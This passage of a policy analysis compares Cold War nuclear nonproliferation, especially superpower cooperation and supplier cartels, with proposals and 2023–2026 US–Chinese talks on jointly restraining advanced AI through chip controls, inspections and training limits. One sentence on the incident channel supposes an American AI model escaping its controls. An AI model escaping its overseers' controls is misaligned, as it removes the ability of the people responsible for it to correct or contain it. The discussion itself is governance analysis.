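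Three kinds of evidence would be harder to explain without coordination. The first is private communication about a particular country, such as Brezhnev's warning to Carter about South Africa in 1977. The second is a superpower giving up something it wanted, as the Soviet Union did when it helped rescue the 1985 review conference. The third is evidence that each side's restraint depends on the other's, so that when one relaxes its policy the other soon does too. There are a few good examples of the first two. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning depends most on the third, and the Soviet response to Israel and Pakistan counts against it.

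Each superpower also relaxed its opposition when it needed the country in question, a pattern Nuti calls a "remarkable symmetry". This looks more like a result of having the same priorities than of keeping an agreement. The superpowers clearly did coordinate on the treaty's text and on export rules, but the evidence that they coordinated against individual countries comes from a few episodes.

### Sellers, buyers and the number of great powers

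In Gheorghe's theory of nuclear trade, suppliers sell nuclear technology, buyers look for the best terms, and the great powers act as *thwarters*, which try to stop dangerous sales. Suppliers compete by cutting prices, offering better equipment and asking fewer questions about how the buyer will use it. A buyer that plays four suppliers off against each other can choose from 210 different groups of four if there are ten suppliers, but only five groups if there are five. These counts exaggerate the advantage of having more suppliers, because a buyer needs only one lenient seller, but more sellers do make one easier to find.

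India shows how this worked in the 1950s. Homi Bhabha, the head of its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955 while the Americans were arranging to supply a research reactor. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that they had a deal with the Soviet Union, and later volunteered details of what Moscow could offer. India also played Britain off against France. The French had proposed to build a reactor over several years under their own authority, but in 1955 Britain gave India the design of a better one.

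The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit proliferation, but without an agreement they competed to sell India nuclear technology, partly because each feared that the other would not do enough to prevent a bomb. Everything essential to India's first bomb nevertheless came from the West. Canada supplied the reactor, the United States supplied the heavy water, and an American company helped design the plant that separated the plutonium. A deal with Moscow might have made Washington less anxious to sell, but it would not have stopped Britain, Canada and France from competing with one another.

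Gheorghe's remedy is a suppliers' cartel, in which every member applies the same rules. It mostly bans the sale of enrichment and reprocessing plants, because a country with only reactors cannot produce the material for a bomb. It also demands inspections of all the buyer's nuclear plants. The great powers have to create the cartel and keep the other suppliers in line. How well they do this depends on their number and on the intensity of their rivalry. Her theory gives five situations, in order from the most proliferation to the least:

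1. several great powers in intense rivalry
2. two great powers in intense rivalry
3. several great powers in mild rivalry
4. two great powers in mild rivalry
5. one great power

According to this list, the United States could act alone most easily when it was the only great power, because no rival could sell to the countries it refused and it could put pressure on the smaller suppliers itself. When there was a second great power, the United States needed that power's cooperation, or at least its restraint. The order also implies that several great powers on tolerable terms would do better than two bitter enemies, so the degree of hostility can matter more than the number of powers.

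To test the theory, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She considers the superpower rivalry intense from 1945 to 1974 and mild from 1975 to 1990, and counts seven new nuclear states in the first period and two in the second. She counts one more from 1991 to 2014. South Africa also disarmed in that last period. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the suppliers' group began in 1975.

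The slowdown after 1974 is smaller than it first appears. The first seven nuclear states include the United States and the Soviet Union, which no cartel could have stopped. Without them, five states got the bomb in thirty years and two in the next sixteen, so the rate fell only from one every six years to one every eight. Gheorghe's sales data also cover whole plants but not components, and Pakistan built its enrichment plant largely from components. Some of the recorded decline may therefore reflect buyers switching to components. "Mild" is also a poor description of the early 1980s, when relations between the superpowers were very bad but the suppliers' guidelines survived.

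Her better evidence concerns the countries that might have followed India. She counts twelve states that, between 1975 and 1980, sought the bomb, sought the capacity to build one quickly, or already had that capacity. Hardly any went on to build one. Miller doubts that export controls explain this, because they applied to everyone, whereas the decline in new weapons programmes was mainly among America's friends.

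The two explanations can largely be reconciled because they concern different stages. American threats affected whether a government started a nuclear weapons program, and export controls affected whether it could finish one. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all started programs, as Miller would expect of countries that depended little on the United States. Only North Korea built a weapon, which is closer to what Gheorghe would expect, although war and inspections also stopped Iraq.

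*The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* challenges her view of a world with one great power. It argues that American dominance gave Russia a stronger reason to compete for influence through nuclear exports, and that Russia replaced the United States as the leading supplier after the Cold War. Bell et al. count the American civilian nuclear industry among the foundations of successful nonproliferation policy, so losing that lead weakened nonproliferation efforts. The damage was limited because Russia still kept to the most important rule, mostly selling reactors under safeguards and not the plants that make bomb material.

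### Where the explanations disagree

All these accounts can explain the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, which had nowhere else to turn when Washington threatened them. The table lists observations on which the accounts differ. None of these observations clearly contradicts the American explanation, partly because it makes no prediction about the Soviet Union's allies.

| Observation | American pressure | Collusion | Nuclear market | What happened |
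|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet allies in Eastern Europe | No prediction | Moscow restrains them | They cannot build a bomb while Moscow is the only seller | None built one, and only Romania, which bought from the West, is known to have separated plutonium secretly |
| Washington tolerates Israel's and Pakistan's programmes | Moscow's policy need not change | Moscow tolerates or helps its own clients' programmes | No prediction | Moscow gave no client a bomb |
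| Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, which depended little on Washington | They start programmes despite American sanctions | Moscow restrains those that depend on it | They start but struggle to finish | All four had programmes, and only North Korea built a bomb |
| One superpower remains after 1991 | Restraint continues among dependent states | Restraint weakens, if it needs two enforcers | Restraint is at its strongest | South Africa disarmed, and North Korea was the only new nuclear state |
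| Russia and China stop cooperating after 2018 | Dependent states still hold back | Enforcement weakens and more states seek the bomb | More states get the bomb | Enforcement weakened, but no new nuclear state has appeared so far |

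## 2023–2026: proposals and talks on joint US–Chinese restraint of AI

Many people who want to limit powerful AI have taken nuclear nonproliferation as their model. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI wrote that the most capable systems would probably need an international inspectorate like the IAEA. Later writers worked out in more detail how to deal with countries that refuse to cooperate, and some want the United States and China to do this together. The two governments have held occasional talks on AI since 2024, but almost entirely about their own systems.

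### Three proposals and what they ask of other countries

Three of these proposals depend on controlling *compute*, the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The most advanced models need thousands of these chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories, so governments may be able to track who has them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the narrowest proposal: governments should keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track high-end chips and stop smugglers, protect the most advanced models from theft, and encourage companies to build in safeguards against misuse. The plan relies mainly on each country's own controls. Most governments should cooperate willingly, since all have reason to keep such tools from terrorists. It would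 be harder to keep them from pariah states. North Korea, for example, does most of its trade with China, so keeping chips out would require Chinese help.

In the better-known part of their strategy, they argue that if one great power tried to dominate the others through AI, the others would sabotage its project, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres. They call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It would have the United States and China coercing each other, which is nearly the opposite of collusion, although the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons while cooperating on the NPT.

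*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024; online July 2025) proposes a new International AI Agency to certify whether each country regulates its most advanced AI properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only certified countries could import state-of-the-art chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where they should be. Later, the chips might contain security features.

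Countries could often get nuclear technology without joining the NPT. Belfield's agreement would avoid this problem as long as every chip supplier kept to it. But Belfield assumes an American-led group. The agency would grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes whose members in 2024 were the United States and friendly countries. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. China could in principle qualify for certification, but it would be joining a system that others had built.

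Only the third proposal makes China an equal partner. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do so safely, which might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks such a system could cause human extinction.

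The proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. One small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring but would struggle to train a banned model.

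The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join once they understand the danger, perhaps encouraged by offers of security and access to AI for permitted uses. Reluctant countries would face sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt its project.

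This closely resembles Coe and Vaynman's account, in which most states comply willingly and a few are coerced. But the United States and China could tolerate far fewer exceptions. Keeping nuclear weapons from thirty other countries was still worthwhile even though Pakistan got them. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, a single developer that succeeded in building it could defeat the agreement. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

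Unlike the NPT, this agreement would also stop the two leaders from advancing. It would still favour countries that already had powerful models, because they could keep using them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. A country without such a model when the agreement began could not train one on that scale, much as India could not join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state. Better training methods would probably narrow the gap, but the agreement would also restrict research into them.

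| Proposal | What it asks of other countries | If they refuse | Who enforces it | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Keep chips and models from terrorists and pariah states | No separate penalty; pariah states lose access to chips | Mainly each government | A rival with some shared interests |
| Belfield | Regulate advanced AI and obtain certification | No advanced chips | Chip exporters and a new agency | Outside the American-led group that starts it |
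| Scher and colleagues | Stop large training runs and admit inspectors | Sanctions, no chips and, as a last resort, disruption | A coalition led by the United States and China | Joint leader |

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

### From Geneva to Lima

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

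Biden and Xi got further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both said that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise at the NPT review conference in 2022, so the new element was China's agreement. The statement did not provide for inspections. It covered only what the two countries would do with their own weapons and set no requirements for India, Pakistan or any other country.

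### The summits of 2026

President Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Xi visited Washington in September, and they met again in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing summit introduced the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and led to a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two summits together produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. Most of the known details of that agreement date from September.

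That month the two governments' trade negotiators discussed AI during their economic consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired the discussion. Unlike the superpowers' separate nonproliferation talks of the early 1980s, the AI talks have little protection from other disputes, because the same officials are also bargaining over tariffs and farm exports.

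On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China published almost the same text the next day, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text used "AI". The White House said both leaders had accepted Trump's term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

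In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States aimed to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi's stated aims were similar but vaguer. Chinese state media reported that he told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In these statements, neither man mentioned keeping advanced AI from other countries.

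The incident channel would let each government warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. But a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima promise well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains such an agreement. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general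 but no limits on military systems. Until China confirms Bessent's version, it is safer to treat it as an American account of the talks.

The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether they met that day or agreed on anything. Some analysts doubt that China wants quick results. The Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen said China's aim in the three summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" (HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026)).

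### Chips and copied models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. By November 2026 the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, which Bessent called second-tier, and they were ordering few. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using better chips in other countries' data centres, with a new rule that took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

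China says the United States is abusing export controls. On 4 December its foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reported. The day before, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Congress he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of *distillation*, training a model on a better model's answers. This can save a developer much of the work of matching the better model, whose owner usually forbids the practice. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

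These disputes make joint restraint of other countries harder to imagine. By the late 1960s both superpowers had nuclear arsenals that the other could not take away, and the NPT did not try to change that. In AI, the United States is still trying to hold China back. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China would have to help enforce limits on third countries while still subject to American limits itself.

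### Have they acted together against anyone?

Cooperation on AI could mean several things, some of which would require much more of the two governments than others. The table compares what the United States and China had done by early December 2026 with what the nuclear superpowers did.

| Kind of cooperation | Nuclear example | American–Chinese record on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Meetings on nonproliferation in the 1980s | Geneva in 2024 and the dialogue since September 2026 |
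| Warning each other of incidents | A 1971 agreement to report nuclear accidents that risked war | A channel agreed in September 2026, with no published procedures |
| Restraining themselves | The NPT's ban on giving nuclear weapons to anyone | The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions and the unwritten understanding of November 2026 |
| Coercing a third state | Pressure on Ukraine in 1993–94 | No known case |

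The incident channel is for each government's own AI accidents, unlike the private message the Soviet Union sent in 1977 to warn the United States about South Africa's test site, which concerned a third country. A warning through the channel that an American model had escaped its controls would help China protect its networks, but it would not help anyone stop a third country from training a similar model.

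The restraint so far is modest. The American and Chinese presidents each promised to keep a human in charge of decisions that few leaders would want to leave to a machine. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that six American companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and set minimum standards for their technical controls by the end of January 2027. That agreement does not depend on what China does.

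An American rule and a Chinese proposal come close to joint action against other countries, but neither is joint. The American rule of 16 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is a company headquartered in the United States. The United States is restricting these third countries in order to restrict China, which objects. The Chinese proposal, which Anews mentions, would control exports of Chinese AI tools that can hack computers and were trained on sensitive data. If the United States adopted a matching rule, the two together would begin to resemble the nuclear suppliers' guidelines of 1975, but there is no sign that the two countries have discussed one.

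When the two governments have acted together towards third countries, they have offered help. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, that called for helping developing countries build their own AI.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would expand the dialogue without necessarily involving joint coercion, because the rules would first bind American and Chinese companies. They could later become a standard for everyone, but the current American government would probably resist that, since Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

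### Objections from other countries

No government has had to respond to a joint American and Chinese demand to limit its AI, but several have objected to American demands. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups of chip buyers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, China and other adversaries could buy almost nothing, and about 120 other countries, including Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland, faced limits. Poland protested, and the European Commission said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, partly because it had offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-class.

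This was fairly close to a secure chips agreement run by one country, and it lasted less than four months. The protests suggest that countries object at least as much to their rank as to the rules, as many did in 1968. Poland could probably have bought as many chips as it needed for some time.

A country that supplies equipment may also refuse to help with enforcement. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. According to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in 2026 that export controls were for his country to decide and that the US Congress should not pass a bill to tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. He also signed a joint statement with China supporting international rules on military AI. France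 was similarly reluctant to follow Washington's lead on nuclear exports in 1974.

China has often spoken for the countries that a joint agreement would restrain. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. If China joined the United States in denying chips to Brazil or Indonesia, it would be doing what it has accused Washington of doing. That would be embarrassing but possible, since China denounced the NPT in the 1960s and later helped to enforce it.

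Other governments want to help write the rules. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree on common AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of Politico's reporting, quotes a person familiar with the plan as saying that success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. Burnham would still need American and Chinese consent. His plan suggests that some countries without the most advanced AI would accept limits on it if they had a say in the rules, as Mexico and Sweden did with the NPT.

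The draft agreement on superintelligence would give most of the countries it restrains little say. Scher and colleagues want as few countries as possible to have the power to change it, so that it can adapt quickly. They would consider adding countries that are powerful or have special leverage over AI development to the Executive Council. The Netherlands might qualify because of ASML, but most of the restrained countries would not.

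## Does the AI landscape meet the theory's conditions?

Coe and Vaynman made no claims about AI, but their theory of nuclear nonproliferation implies conditions under which two rivals could keep other countries from acquiring a technology. The rivals must dominate its supply, and both must be worse off when other countries acquire it. They need leverage over the countries most likely to defy them and a way to detect defiance. Those countries must also be few, so most others must be content to go without the technology. The United States and China may have more leverage over other countries in AI than the superpowers had in 1968, but they do not yet act as if they lose when others catch up.

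### Two leaders and one chip supply

The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else in building AI models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The American lead in compute is larger. A 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found about 75 per cent of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, but it covered at most about a fifth of the world's total. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that most AI chips are still in American data centres, but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

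The best AI chips come from a few American allies and partners. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of them, mostly to designs by American companies such as Nvidia. It uses machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and other equipment and chemicals from Japan. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. China makes AI chips too, but they are less advanced and its factories cannot produce enough of them.

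China is therefore a strong developer of models but a weak supplier of chips. In 1975 the Soviet Union could sell reactors, fuel and heavy water, so the United States needed it in the suppliers' group. The United States and its partners can already refuse to supply Brazil with advanced chips without consulting China. They would need China mainly to refrain from undermining that refusal, which it could do by exporting its own chips or publishing models that Brazilians can download.

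A bigger difference from the Cold War is that Washington aims its chip controls at China, the partner that collusion would need. Trade restrictions alone do not rule out collusion, since the superpowers negotiated and enforced the NPT while the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom. But CoCom did not keep the Soviet Union from being a nuclear equal, whereas the chip controls restrict China's access to the same technology that it and the United States would be keeping from others.

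The Baruch Plan of 1946 may be a closer precedent for AI than the NPT. In it, the United States offered to hand its nuclear monopoly to an international body that would control all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. As long as China is behind in chips, it could likewise see a joint limit on advanced AI as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

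### What would the two countries lose?

According to *Durable institution under fire?*, the superpowers opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to keep their military advantages, retain influence over their allies and avoid being dragged into nuclear wars between weaker states. Foreign AI developers do not yet threaten any of these interests very much. Mistral, the leading French developer, makes France a little less dependent on American models, but it trails the American companies and trains its models on American chips.

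For now, the American and Chinese governments both see advantages in spreading AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, which wins them users abroad. This resembles the 1950s, when each superpower offered other countries research reactors to gain influence. Neither government has yet had the kind of trouble with an ally's AI that the superpowers had with the French and Chinese bombs.

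Fear of accidents or misuse could give rivals another reason to cooperate. They sometimes work together on risks that neither can manage alone, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) show in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The United States and China, for example, have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrencies. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. AI safety research is harder to share, because some techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues think methods for checking compliance with an agreement would be among the safer subjects to work on together.

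Terrorist misuse of AI is the easiest basis for joint action. A group that used AI to make a biological weapon would threaten both China and the United States, and neither government would lose much by stopping the group.

Accidents are a weaker reason to restrain third countries. The developers most likely to lose control of a very powerful AI system are those building one, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Fear of accidents therefore gives the two governments more reason to restrain each other than to restrain a country like Brazil, at least until other countries get closer to the frontier.

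Leaders in both countries would put this fear above the quarrel over chips only if they believed that a disaster would hurt them whoever was ahead. Several works that Hatz reviews contrast the present disagreement about AI's risks with the shared alarm after Hiroshima. A serious accident might produce similar alarm, but it might also make each government more determined to control the technology before the other did.

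### The case for building on chips

Supporters of joint restraint can point out that fewer companies supply advanced AI chips than ever supplied nuclear equipment. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips also make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments could control them without restricting ordinary electronics. Belfield thinks a registry of these chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

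This could allow collusion to succeed even if many countries were unwilling, relaxing the theory's condition that spoilers must be few. Once governments control a handful of factories, enforcing a refusal against thirty countries takes more inspectors than against three, but not ten times as many.

The leverage would also last. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot buy enough of them in advance to stay at the frontier. Moscow had similar leverage over Eastern Europe, whose reactors needed regular deliveries of Soviet fuel. A country that lost its supply of chips could not easily replace it either, because, as Barnett notes, new methods of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. If the United States and its partners refused to sell, and China agreed not to sell either, a government that wanted to train an advanced model would have almost nowhere to buy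 the chips.

However, some of the most likely spoilers are countries whose help this plan requires. In September 2025 ASML bought about 11 per cent of Mistral and became its largest shareholder, so it has a direct interest in a developer that the plan might restrain. South Korea, which makes the memory, also has companies that train large models. Belfield thinks the chip-producing countries support the current controls partly because they share American worries about China. If China became a partner, they would have less reason to help.

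### Efficiency gains and the number of spoilers

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100 units of compute today. If efficiency gains cut the requirement to a third each year, it will take about 33 units after one year and 11 after two. If they cut it to a sixth each year, it will take about 3 after two years.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fifteen governments would defy a ban if they could. Breaking it takes 100 units of compute today, but four of them can each gather only 12 in secret and the other eleven only 3, so nobody needs coercing yet. After two years, threefold annual gains would let the four break the ban, and sixfold annual gains would let all fifteen do so. In the earlier example, one superpower could coerce up to five spoilers and two could coerce up to ten. One superpower could therefore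 still cope with threefold gains, but even two could not cope with sixfold gains.

The real rate is very uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. Their range was less than twofold to about fivefold. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The table applies several rates to DeepSeek-R1's training run of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The last column assumes sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

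| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years (now = 100) | Time for sixteen chips to train a model equal to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 8 years |
| 3-fold | 11 | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 | 80 days |
| 60-fold | 0.03 | 19 hours |

These times are underestimates, because sixteen chips do not have enough memory to train a model of that size without slow workarounds. Efficiency gains may also help small developers less than large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the measured gains appear only at large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly. Some of the best methods are also trade secrets, so a government with a hidden cluster might not know how to use it as well as OpenAI or DeepSeek could.

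It also matters whether the danger comes from a fixed level of capability or from being ahead. The leaders benefit from efficiency gains as well, so a country that reaches today's frontier in two years may still be two years behind. That lag would be reassuring if the main worry were military advantage, but not if it were that someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, because the model would be just as useful for that however far the leaders had advanced.

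Governments could respond by lowering the legal limit on training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit, using tests that show when a model matches an older one with less compute. The EU's AI law already lets the European Commission change the law's compute threshold without a full parliamentary vote. But with each reduction, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters, which have many more owners. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, as Barnett imagines, inspectors would have to watch almost everyone.

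For this reason, Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict research on efficiency to restrain AI for more than a few months. He sees some hope in the small number of researchers who can advance the frontier, since others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. Watching these researchers would achieve much less if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

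Nuclear technology also became easier to acquire, because gas centrifuges made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide. But a bomb still needed kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium. No advance cut that amount to a ninth in two years, so inspectors could keep looking for the same materials for decades.

### Models that anyone can download

A country that can download an advanced model does not have to train one. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. Barnett estimates that the largest are about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. A developer may need tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, but a user needs only a few to run it.

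Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. A year earlier, it had put the gap at about one year. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models, many of which are open, had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. These figures come from test scores, which can make a model look better than it is in practical use. Even so, a government that waits a year can probably get most of the leading models' current capabilities without training a model itself.

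This problem corresponds more to Article I of the NPT than to Article II. A promise by Brazil not to train an advanced model would achieve little if American and Chinese companies kept publishing theirs. The two governments would first have to restrain their own developers.

Private companies decide whether to publish AI model weights, whereas governments owned or licensed almost every organization that handled bomb material. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all published weights as part of their company strategy. Washington and Beijing could forbid this, but Barnett expects the companies to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation. They might well succeed, since Belfield reports that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

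A published model also cannot be recalled. When Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, officials could count the warheads as they left for Russia, but nobody has found a way to prove that a government has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett concludes that restraint has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model. With nuclear weapons, the superpowers had time to learn from the first few nuclear states and still limit how many followed.

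### Could anyone find a secret programme?

Inspectors with broad powers have a good record of catching violations of nuclear agreements. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the most thorough inspection systems in wide use have had no known major failures. Earlier IAEA inspections concentrated on the plants that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, including Iraq's.

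AI chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they do not give off radiation. But a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is visible to satellites, and chipmakers keep sales records. Baker thinks inspectors could check large training runs about as reliably, and at about the same cost, as they check nuclear plants. This would first require engineers to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments to set up a limited inspection system that they can expand later. In August 2026, three years after Baker wrote, Barnett said the necessary chip-monitoring methods still had to advance beyond prototypes.

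Governments may not have time to build such a system gradually. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took more than a decade to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections. If compute requirements fell threefold a year for a decade, they would be about 59,000 times lower. Developers might also learn to spread one training run across many clusters connected by the internet, each too small to attract attention.

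Collusion also requires that each partner can see whether the other is secretly helping its own clients. Shipments of thousands of chips are difficult to hide from a rival's intelligence agencies, although smugglers move smaller numbers. Transferring a model is much easier to hide. If China gave Pakistan a copy of an unpublished model, or the United States gave one to Israel, the other government might never find out.

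### Would most countries be content to abstain?

Most countries would lose very little by promising not to train a leading model. Belfield expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and data centres that use as much power as a city of a million people. A country like Bolivia will not build such a data centre, with or without an agreement. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, and that Barnett builds on, would also let countries keep using existing models, which is probably what matters to many governments.

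For countries that have an AI industry or expect to have one, giving up advanced AI would be a greater sacrifice than giving up nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon earns no money, and the NPT left its members free to sell reactors and even enriched uranium. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose a product that its companies could sell to businesses around the world. It might also worry about its hospitals, banks and armed forces depending on foreign suppliers. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large buyers of chips, to resent limits on their access.

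Countries would also gain less from each other's restraint than Sweden hoped to gain from West Germany's in the 1960s. Few governments today would feel much safer if a neighbour promised not to train a large language model. This could change if AI gave armies a decisive advantage, but then countries with dangerous neighbours, such as India and Pakistan, would also have more reason to cheat.

### The case against

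The case for basing AI nonproliferation on chips assumes that China would help. The United States would need China to stop its companies from publishing strong models and exporting AI chips. But these are two of the ways China can respond to American chip controls, because open models win it users and influence, and making its own chips leaves it less dependent on American ones. The United States could relax the controls in exchange, as it lifted sanctions on Russia's arms exporter shortly before Russia voted to punish Iran in 2010. Relaxing the controls would be a far bigger concession than lifting those sanctions, since American officials currently care more about staying ahead of China than about keeping AI from anyone else.

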